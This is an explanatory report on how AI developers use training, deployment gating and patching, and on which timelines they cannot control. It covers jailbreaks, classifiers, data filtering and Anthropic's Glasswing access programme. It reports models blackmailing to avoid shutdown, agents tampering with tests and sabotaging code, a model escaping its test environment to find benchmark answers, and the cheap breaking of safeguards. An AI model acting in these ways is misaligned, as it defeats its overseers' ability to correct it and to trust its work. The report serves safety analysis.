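# Which AI safety timelines developers control and which they only react to

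## The three levers and the timelines they act on

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models, which learn from large collections of text, images and code and can write, program, plan and answer questions on almost any subject. These abilities can also help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, and a model can act in ways its developer never intended. Developers have three levers against these harms. Training shapes what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Deployment gating means deciding whether, when and to whom to make the model available, and with which safeguards. Post-release patching means changing the model or its safeguards once people are using it.

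Other people's schedules limit what each lever can achieve. A developer can delay its own release by a month, but it cannot delay a rival's or make a hospital install a software update. Attackers and governments also move at their own pace. The central question is therefore how much risk a single developer can remove when others control several of the timelines that matter.

### One model, from training data to later fixes

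Suppose a company builds a language model to sell as a chatbot and coding assistant. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from over 100 experts, divides such a project into six stages, which overlap in practice.

The training lever applies from the first stage of development, when the company collects and cleans data. The company can use data filtering to remove material on a dangerous subject, so that the model never learns from it. During pre-training, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. It includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers usually alternate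 between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company that discovers a problem late has good reason to look for a cheaper remedy than starting again.

Some of the tests measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. Developers use the results for deployment gating. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the policy also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. An internal advisory group recommends what level of protection a model needs, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice. OpenAI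 therefore makes its own deployment decisions, although a committee of its board oversees them.

Before launch, the developer combines the model with the other parts of a product, such as a chat window, web access and filters. One such filter is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The developer may then open access gradually, first to its own staff and outside testers, then to selected customers, and finally to the public. Internal use also counts as deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, followed by a process for responding to incidents.

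After general release, the developer watches how people use the model and fixes what goes wrong. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists responses that range from patching one weakness to cutting off public access, with identity checks on users and broader fixes to the safeguards in between.

The levers differ more in timing than in technique. Installing a safety classifier as a condition of launch is part of deployment gating, while retraining the same classifier a month later is post-release patching. More refusal training also counts as patching if the retrained model is meant to replace a version that people already use.

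Nearly all of this later work assumes a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor, change or stop its use. The alternative is an open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and modify its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all depend on control over access, which a developer permanently gives up when it publishes the weights. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

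### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have refused. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request, while a narrow one works for only a few, sometimes for a single task. Definitions of "universal" differ slightly. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests, potentially in unrelated fields. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) requires only that the technique open up an entire class of harmful behaviour, such as offensive hacking. People could therefore disagree about whether a jailbreak that works on every hacking request and nothing else is universal, even if they agree on how dangerous it is.

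A classifier with its boundary exactly between harmful and harmless requests would leave no room for error, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to also block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra area a safety margin. If a jailbreak unlocks only requests within the margin, the company classes it as minor, because it would not much mind the model answering them. The margin also makes the model refuse some reasonable requests from ordinary users. A developer can widen the margin to catch more attacks, but this will frustrate more programmers who are only trying to fix their own code.

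Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Developers therefore stack several imperfect safeguards, so that an attack that passes one may still fail at the next. This approach is called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* update on technical safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) groups these layers by stage, from training through deployment to monitoring after release. Beyond these layers, protection depends on society's own ability to resist harm and recover from it, to which developers can at most contribute.

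### Misuse and misalignment

How much a safeguard achieves depends on where the bad intention comes from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy against severe harm, uses the source of the intention to distinguish misuse from misalignment. In misuse, a person deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker asks for help attacking a power grid. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. For example, it might give a confident wrong answer that passes human checking, even though it has the information to know the answer is wrong. "Knowingly" is defined broadly and includes biases that training has instilled and that the system does not try to hide.

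If a model refuses to help someone do harm, that person may be able to get the same help from a substitute, such as another model, a conventional hacking tool or a manual. Safeguards against misuse prevent harm only to the extent that attackers lack a substitute or find the available ones too weak, too expensive or too much trouble.

Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, a jailbreak's rating depends on what it gives an attacker beyond what other tools already provide. In one of its worked examples, a hypothetical jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a very serious software flaw, in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw at that time, the jailbreak helps an attacker a great deal. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new and its rating falls to zero, even though the model does the same thing.

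Substitutes can come from the largest companies as well as from obscure ones. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI compared how well four leading models' safeguards held up when testers attacked each of them in the same way. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but the testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. An attacker stopped by the stronger safeguards could apparently have switched to one of the other two models for very little money. Switching may not have been worthwhile, however, because the cost of breaking a model's safeguards does not show how good the model is at the attacker's task.

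A developer's own effort is worth more against misalignment than against a kind of misuse for which good substitutes exist, because an attacker can switch to a substitute. Suppose a developer finds that its coding agent sometimes tampers with the tests that check its work, and trains the agent to stop. If the training succeeds, a rival's release won't make the agent start again. The rival's agent may have the same fault, which would still need to be fixed.

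Misalignment can also do damage before anyone outside the company has access to the model. A capable model may misbehave during training or testing, when it has tools and a connection to internal systems, so its release date is a poor guide to when this risk begins. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards for research as well as for deployment.

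Work on one risk can make the other worse. A system that reliably does what its users want is safer for most people to use, but also more useful to the few who want to do harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk that people will misuse future, generally intelligent systems with catastrophic results, although techniques that avoid this are possible in principle. The categories can also overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights out of the company.

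Shah and colleagues also describe structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems and which no change to a single person or system would have prevented. They leave these risks out of their technical plan because they are much harder for a developer to address. Competitive pressure to release early is a structural risk, and it directly affects who controls the timelines.

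### Who sets the pace

Four intervals come up repeatedly. Time to fix runs from when a developer learns of a jailbreak until a working fix is in place. Capability lag is the time between a capability appearing in one group of models and appearing in another, usually in closed models first and open-weight models later. For cyber skills, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months. A head start is the period in which selected defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have. The patch gap is the time between a fix for ordinary, non-AI software becoming visible and users installing it. This gap is dangerous because, as Anthropic notes, attackers can sometimes build an exploit after seeing the patch.

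| Timeline | What starts it | Who sets its pace | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training content | The developer chooses data and training methods | The developer | Filter data, add refusal training, pause or repeat a training run |
| Release date | A model nears the end of training and testing | The developer, under commercial pressure | Delay, release in stages or withhold the model |
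| Access rules | The developer first lets people use the model | The developer, for as long as the model stays hosted | Check identities, limit uses, widen or withdraw access |
| Time to fix | The developer learns of a jailbreak | The developer, within the limits of what is technically possible | Retrain a classifier, tighten access or suspend the model |
| Jailbreak discovery | Testers or users get access | Researchers and attackers | Search first, reward people who report flaws, make attacks costlier |
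| Rival capability | A competitor begins work on a similar capability | The competitor | Guard its own weights and methods, and prepare defenders |
| Open-weight release | Some developer publishes a model's weights | The publisher, until publication; nobody afterwards | Test and decide before publishing its own weights; prepare for other people's |
| Attacker adoption | A useful capability comes within attackers' reach | Attackers | Detect and ban them on its hosted models, and share warnings |
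| Software patching | Someone finds a flaw in a piece of software | Software makers and the people who install updates | Give defenders early access and help them write fixes |
| Government orders | A law takes effect or an official issues an order | Governments | Comply, supply evidence, arrange testing in advance |

A developer that chooses a model's release date also chooses when the public can start looking for jailbreaks and when attackers can first try to use the model, but it does not control how quickly they make progress. Rival capability is even harder to hold back, because competitors may already be well advanced when the developer makes its choice. OpenAI writes in its cybersecurity action plan that frontier cyber capability is unlikely to stay with a few American labs for long. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a later OpenAI policy paper, calls the present a "defender's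 window", a brief period in which defenders may have the advantage. A developer can help defenders use that period, but most of the software they must repair does not belong to the developer.

Outside timelines can also change decisions that formally belong to the developer. OpenAI has said that it may adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. This reasoning makes sense for misuse, because withholding dangerous help prevents less harm when it is available elsewhere. It applies poorly to misalignment, since a competitor's carelessness doesn't make a developer's own model safer. Governments also influence these decisions through law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit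 California's frontier AI act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

One common measure of what a release adds is its marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. This accounts for substitutes, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small, individually acceptable increases can add up to a large one. A developer's share of the risk will look small when measured against the world on release day, but may look much larger against a world in which its competitors had also held back.

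## Training: what is settled before a model is released

A developer can train its own model differently without anyone's cooperation, and a fault it removes during training never reaches users. Rivals, attackers and the users of vulnerable software therefore have less influence over training than over the other levers. But although the developer picks the data, exercises and rewards, the resulting abilities and habits only partly match its intentions, and some are far harder to change later than others.

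### What each kind of training changes

Refusal training changes how a model answers and leaves most of its knowledge in place. The developer gathers harmful requests and similar harmless ones, and decides how the model should answer each. Further training makes the desired answers more likely. In a common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate competing answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers also attack their own models and train them to resist the attacks that worked, but attackers keep finding new ones. Bengio and colleagues report that people who had ten attempts to get past the safeguards on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 succeeded about half the time, although the rate was falling.

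Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), attribute this weakness to the way training of this kind typically adds a "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact underneath, so a little more training can revive them. Refusals on a hosted model last until somebody finds a jailbreak, but once the weights are public, other people can train the refusals away.

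Data filtering removes text about a subject from the training data to keep the model from learning it. Filtering takes little compute, but it has an effect only when the developer trains a model on the filtered text. To filter out a subject that a finished model has learned, the developer would have to repeat the weeks or months of pre-training. The developer therefore has to choose which subjects to filter before it has a model to test.

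Training on values is supposed to give a model a general disposition, so that it behaves well in situations its developer never thought of. Anthropic, for example, has written a "constitution" that sets out how its Claude models should act and why. It trains the models on documents about the constitution, on stories about AI systems that behave well, and on conversations in which good judgement matters. This training can take place after the main pre-training run, so the developer can revise it without repeating that run.

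Two releases from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, give a rough idea of how long a new round of post-training takes. The company launched its open-weight model Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It released the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more post-training. The post-training done in those fourteen weeks covered hundreds of kinds of task, so correcting a single behaviour should take much less time.

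### Leaving a subject out

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never learned a dangerous subject resists tampering better than one that learned it but was trained not to discuss it. They trained several language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used all the text for one model and removed material related to biological weapons for the others.

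The filter had two steps. First, a word search checked each text against a list of key terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 relevant biology documents. Texts with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the collection, were kept. A small classifier then read the rest and removed what it classified as relevant to weapons. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model and ran for about a day and a half on 80 chips. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the main training text. This must have removed plenty of harmless biology too, but the team preferred that to missing dangerous material.

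The usual exam for checking what the models don't know is multiple-choice and covers harmless knowledge that overlaps with weapons work, but always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering did not reduce their knowledge of unrelated subjects.

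The team then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for up to 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models whose safeguards came from post-training. Earlier researchers had undone most post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps. Even retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly disabled the best post-training safeguards, but it taught the filtered models nothing about weapons. This matters in practice because companies routinely adapt open-weight models to their own data and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

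Each attempt to restore the knowledge took only about 17 hours on two chips. A government or a rich criminal group could use far more computing power, so the experiment sets a minimum for how much is needed to undo the filter but doesn't show how much would be enough. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remains in its training data.

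Filtered models can still use information that somebody gives them, and they did well when the questions came with a passage containing the answer. Adding a post-training safeguard helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together. How much this matters depends on who has the documents. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can find the right text with a search tool could read it without the model, so the model may add little.

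The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model, because the developer could leave knowledge of dangerous biology out of the model and let only trusted researchers connect it to a library on the subject. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related method that keeps such knowledge inside the model but confines it to separate modules, which the developer can switch on or off.

O'Brien and colleagues had less success when they not only filtered the training data but also taught some models false biology. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' exam scores. The team suspects that the invented texts made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

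Results for image models are much less favourable to filtering. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) studies a proposal to remove all pictures of children from training data so that a model cannot produce abuse images. The experiments used a harmless stand-in for the forbidden material, a child wearing glasses. The best of more than 20 automatic detection methods found 94% of the children, which would leave millions undetected in a collection of billions of images. Filtered models still produced the stand-in within 12 requests, and a short retraining removed the remaining protection. Retraining could restore the concept even after a perfect filter. Filtering also made the models worse at innocent requests, such as for a picture of a playground.

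These results need not contradict each other. A child's appearance is a single visual concept, which a model can learn from a few examples. Expertise in biology consists of many separate facts, so restoring it takes much more material. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Filtering therefore looks most promising where an attacker would need a large body of specialised knowledge that is hard to reassemble. Hacking fits that description less well because much of it is ordinary programming.

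### What a drop of 9.5 points buys

Moonshot tried filtering to limit hacking ability, on a model about 400 times the size of those in the biology experiment. As the company scaled up post-training for K3.1 Pro, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the data for mid-training (a stage between pre-training and post-training) and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed both from the version it intended to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

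Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, which allows a direct comparison that developers rarely publish. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%. The earlier K3 had solved 33.3%.

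The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%, which is a real obstacle for someone who needs one particular exploit to work. But they removed only about a sixth of the 57.2 points that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

An attacker could also make up for some of the loss by trying more often. If, for simplicity, every attempt at every task has the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of succeeding within three attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. This equals 0.81 for the released model, so *p* is about 43%, compared with 54% for the unfiltered version. The released model would therefore need four or five attempts to reach the 90.5% that the unfiltered version reaches in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and extra attempts help little with those that are too hard for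 the model, so the true handicap is probably larger. Still, someone who runs the weights on their own machines pays only for computing time, and nobody monitors the failures. Moonshot published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. Moonshot reports that V4.1-Flash, an open model from its Chinese competitor DeepSeek, scores 85.7% on the same test, and that the best closed models score higher still. K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model without the filtering, but now scores below it. Moonshot can therefore argue that its release added little to what attackers could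 already download. However, the availability of DeepSeek's model also makes the cuts less effective, since an attacker can recover about half of the 9.5 points by switching to it.

Two differences from the biology experiment may explain why filtering achieved less here. Moonshot built on K3, so it started filtering only after pre-training, when the model had presumably already been trained on a good deal of text about software security. It also deliberately kept the coding skills that exploit writing depends on. A single comparison can't separate these explanations. If the late start was the main cause, Moonshot could do better by filtering its next model's data from the beginning. If coding skill was the main cause, a stronger filter would also damage the product, because programming is much of what customers pay for.

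### How far good behaviour carries over

Substitutes matter much less for misalignment, so a developer gains more from successful training against it. The hard part is telling whether a model has learned to behave well or only to pass a certain kind of test.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took drastic steps in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. Training on examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the reasoning behind the good choice, the rate fell to 3%.

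The team then used conversations that looked very different from the test: the user faced an ethical dilemma, and the model only gave advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced misbehaviour to less than a third of its previous level, although they also differed greatly from the test scenarios. Training can thus carry over to situations it did not cover, at least when it conveys reasons.

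Training on scenarios that resemble the test generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial dilemmas of this sort and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer that trains on cases close to its own test can bring the score near zero and still learn very little about how the model behaves in other situations.

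Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the improvement would survive further training. They trained several versions of a small Claude model on different material, then put them all through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that began better aligned stayed ahead on all three measures throughout. But the reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, so this was a fairly gentle test. Training that rewards a model only for finishing a difficult coding job might erode alignment faster.

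AI agents can now do some of this repair work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that worked on ten known faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training data and methods, tested them and tried again. They found fixes for all ten faults without making the models less capable. On deception, their best method closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. The methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models more than four times as large.

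If such methods hold up on leading models, a developer could soon correct a known fault quickly and cheaply. But Chen and colleagues picked faults that already had public tests. The agents could improve their methods only because they had a score to work towards, and there is no such score for a fault that nobody has noticed.

Researchers keep finding new faults in models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, putting false labels on data meant for monitoring AI, and coaching whistleblowers.

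The advice experiment is encouraging, but it was a case study of one kind of misbehaviour. For now, the safest assumption is that training has fixed the behaviour measured on tests that the training did not imitate, and that everything else is uncertain.

### Abilities the developer did not plan

Developers can also be surprised by what their models are able to do. Z.ai, another Chinese company, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* credits post-training with every improvement. These are the company's results on three hacking tests:

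| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw in a program | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Get through successive stages of an attack on a browser component | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two hours per task | Build a working exploit | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task | Build a working exploit | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |

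The model improved only slightly at triggering known flaws, where its predecessor was already good, but it improved two- to fourfold at turning flaws into attacks. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) concludes that models can still improve at these tasks without any change to their underlying design.

Reports disagree about whether Z.ai intended the model to become good at finding vulnerabilities. The model card calls the skill "emergent" and states that it "developed faster than we expected" as post-training grew. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Bitdoze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a set of slides about the launch, also lists vulnerability discovery as part of the training mix.

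Both accounts can be true. Z.ai probably trained the model to find flaws and was surprised by how much better it became at exploiting them. "Emergent" would then describe the size of the improvement, not its origin. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie advertised the model as "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA.

Moonshot's experience was similar. Maier writes that nobody trained K3.1 Pro to hack on purpose, but that seems too charitable, since its reinforcement learning included security tasks. Either way, Moonshot's models improved quickly at hacking. AISI and its American counterpart had tested the original K3 and found it well behind the leading models at writing exploits. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. K3's safeguards did not stop it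 from attempting the attacks. After one more round of post-training, K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test.

Unwanted habits can appear in the same unplanned way. Constantin writes that K3 escaped from a test environment in August and went online to find the answers to a benchmark. A model that has learned to get past every obstacle in a coding task may treat the restrictions of its test environment as another obstacle, although nobody has shown that this happened with K3.

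A developer can respond by testing throughout post-training, because a check on the base model would have missed most of the hacking ability in both GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro. If a dangerous skill appears, the company can still remove the exercises that teach it, as Moonshot did, or decide not to release the model. It cannot control what others do with a base model whose weights are already public. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 when Z.ai turned the same base into GLM-5.3. Another organisation with enough computing power and suitable exercises could have tried to do the same, so a published model's abilities are not entirely settled when it is released.

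## Deployment gating: deciding who gets a model and when

When post-training produces an ability that nobody planned, the developer still has the model on its own computers. It can keep the model inside the company, give a few outsiders access, sell it with some functions blocked, or open it to everyone. With a hosted model the developer can reverse these choices, so it can start with a small group and widen access as it learns more. A developer of open-weight models can also delay release, as Z.ai did for two weeks, but it can't take the model back after release.

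### From a test result to a decision

Deployment gating starts with tests of what the model could do for a malicious user or by itself. For hacking tests, developers normally run the model without the safeguards it will have at release, because otherwise a low score might only show that a filter works. The developer then compares the results with a threshold it set beforehand.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can stand in for the few hundred specialists whose expertise a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. Another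 threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. The last concerns automated research, and Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress.

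Each threshold requires particular safeguards. Those for the lower weapons threshold include safety classifiers, jailbreak testing by staff and paid outsiders, and protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's staff describe the remaining risk in a report. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate, so, as at OpenAI, the people who run the business also decide whether a model can be released.

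The tests are less exact than this procedure suggests. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason before it answers, which makes a model look less capable than it is. By February 2026 the company found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, and the judgement had become more subjective than it would have liked. Its current policy calls for a strong argument that the risk is under control, but does not specify the tests that will settle such questions. This suits the present state of testing but gives outsiders less to check.

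OpenAI's policy includes a threshold for hacking, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers it. Anthropic nevertheless made the best-known gating decision of 2026, which concerned hacking.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in stages. It announced the model in February but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

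By then, two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own replication of the full-size model. They released it in August 2019, about six months after OpenAI first withheld the original, and had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's delay gave researchers some time to study machine-written text, but waiting longer could not have kept such a model out of circulation.

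A leading model now costs far more to reproduce than GPT-2 did. It also usually stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can gate access by giving different people different versions of it, which was impossible with GPT-2's published weights.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws within a few weeks, nearly all of them without human guidance. Many were critical, and some were in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker could have used the same ability, and Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was worried about large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks within the year.

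Anthropic therefore gave the model to organisations that could fix important software. Eleven launch partners joined it in Project Glasswing. They were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and test their own systems by attacking them.

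Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, since much of the world's shared software depends on maintainers with little money. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

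On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water, healthcare and communications systems. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations that maintain code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

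About 200 organisations now had the model. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need similar tools, so Glasswing had reached at most one in a thousand of them. It covered a much larger share of the world's vulnerable software, because partners such as Apple and the Linux Foundation can repair code that runs on a vast number of machines. The partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws by then, but finding a flaw is much quicker than getting everyone to install the repair.

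Choosing the partners also gave Anthropic unusual influence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that both companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm without access may lose business to one that has it, however good its staff are. A hospital or small software company without an invitation gains nothing directly from the programme but is still exposed to attack if the capability spreads.

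### The same model, with and without safeguards

Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing the restriction. It has the full abilities of the underlying model, but safety classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which somebody collects a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier detects such a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. It made the classifiers broad so that it could release the model sooner, and for the time being they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry. Business customers had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days, to help it detect attacks spread over many requests.

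Glasswing partners could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted. In April Anthropic controlled who could use the model at all, and from June it controlled who could use it without certain safeguards. An organisation admitted on 2 June had Mythos Preview for only a week before the public got Fable 5, but it kept its head start in hacking ability for as long as the safeguards held and no rival offered the same ability.

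On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it, and as far as it knew every other developer, had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it considered its safeguards good enough. The work was presumably almost complete by 2 June, since Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch. But outsiders could not have predicted the release date from a published standard, because Anthropic had not said how well the safeguards would have to perform.

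Anthropic had good but incomplete evidence that its safeguards worked. In its own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody was trying to evade them. Outside researchers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for flaws in return for rewards and found no universal jailbreak, though AISI had made progress towards one during a short initial test. Anthropic released the model anyway, accepting a risk that it would have to manage by patching. It aimed to make any remaining jailbreak slow and expensive enough that it could detect and stop the attacker before the method came into wide use.

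Access to the version with fewer safeguards has since become much wider. After an interruption of almost three weeks in June, when a US government order led Anthropic to suspend both models, the company extended its programme for verified security professionals. Since 6 October it has offered three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out as follows:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
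|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and the development of tools for them | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

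The original Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government identity document and describe the work. Organisations that want a higher tier must also confirm, among other things, that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every tier. Approval covers only an applicant's own systems and independent research, so a company that wants to serve customers with the model needs separate permission. Anthropic generally keeps records of use and can withdraw access at any time.

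Within six months, Anthropic went from giving access to about 50 chosen organisations to running a process in which an independent researcher can expect an answer in two days. Some impostors will probably get through checks that fast. The tiers limit the damage, because Defense Access removes fewer safeguards than the tiers above it and Anthropic can still see what the user does. Slower and stricter checks would keep out more attackers, but also more of the people who maintain widely used software in their spare time.

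### A gate closed for misalignment

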